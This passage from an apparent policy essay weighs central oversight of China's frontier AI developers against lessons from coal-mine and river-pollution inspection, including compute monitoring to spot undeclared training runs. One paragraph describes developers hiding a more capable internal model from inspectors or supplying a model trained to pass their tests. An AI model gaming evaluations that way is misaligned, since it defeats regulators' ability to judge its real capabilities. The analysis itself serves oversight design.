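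It would also be hard to decide which local government to blame. A mine disaster happens in a particular county, and a river station can identify pollution from just upstream. But someone in another country could misuse an AI model developed in Hangzhou, so counting accidents in Hangzhou would not show whether its officials were careful. Penalties would have to depend on the developer's location rather than the victims'.

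### Few developers, but still room to hide

Direct supervision should be easier for frontier AI than for coal, because the central government knows who China's few leading developers are. A national agency could test every major model from nine companies much more easily than it could watch every small mine in Shanxi.

But a short list of companies is not enough on its own. The 94 key state mines behind Jia and Nie's results were large and well known to Beijing, yet their death rate rose under provincial inspection. Liushenyu was on a central risk list, but its managers hid whole work areas. An AI developer could similarly show inspectors a safe public model while using a more capable one internally, or give them a version trained to pass their tests.

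The small number of developers would help more if central inspectors monitored them continuously. Inspectors could receive computing records directly from data centres, much as Beijing receives readings from automatic water stations, and compare them with the models each company had declared. A large training run with no corresponding model would be a reason to visit. This would make it harder for developers to conceal work in China, though it would not show whether a model was dangerous, and developers could still train models abroad.

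Central inspectors would also have to be willing to act against important companies. The environmental inspections had their shortest-lived effect at power plants that answered to the central government, and the river stations had no clear effect on state-owned companies. Even a private AI developer might expect lenient treatment from inspectors at any level of government if Beijing sees it as essential to competition with the United States.

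Once the mandatory standard for autonomous driving is in force, researchers could compare how strictly cities apply it when their Party secretaries are just below and just above the age limit for promotion. If secretaries still eligible for promotion allowed more vehicles that failed the standard, promotion incentives would be weakening a central government safety rule. If they allowed fewer, Beijing would probably have made safety count in their evaluations, as it did with river pollution.
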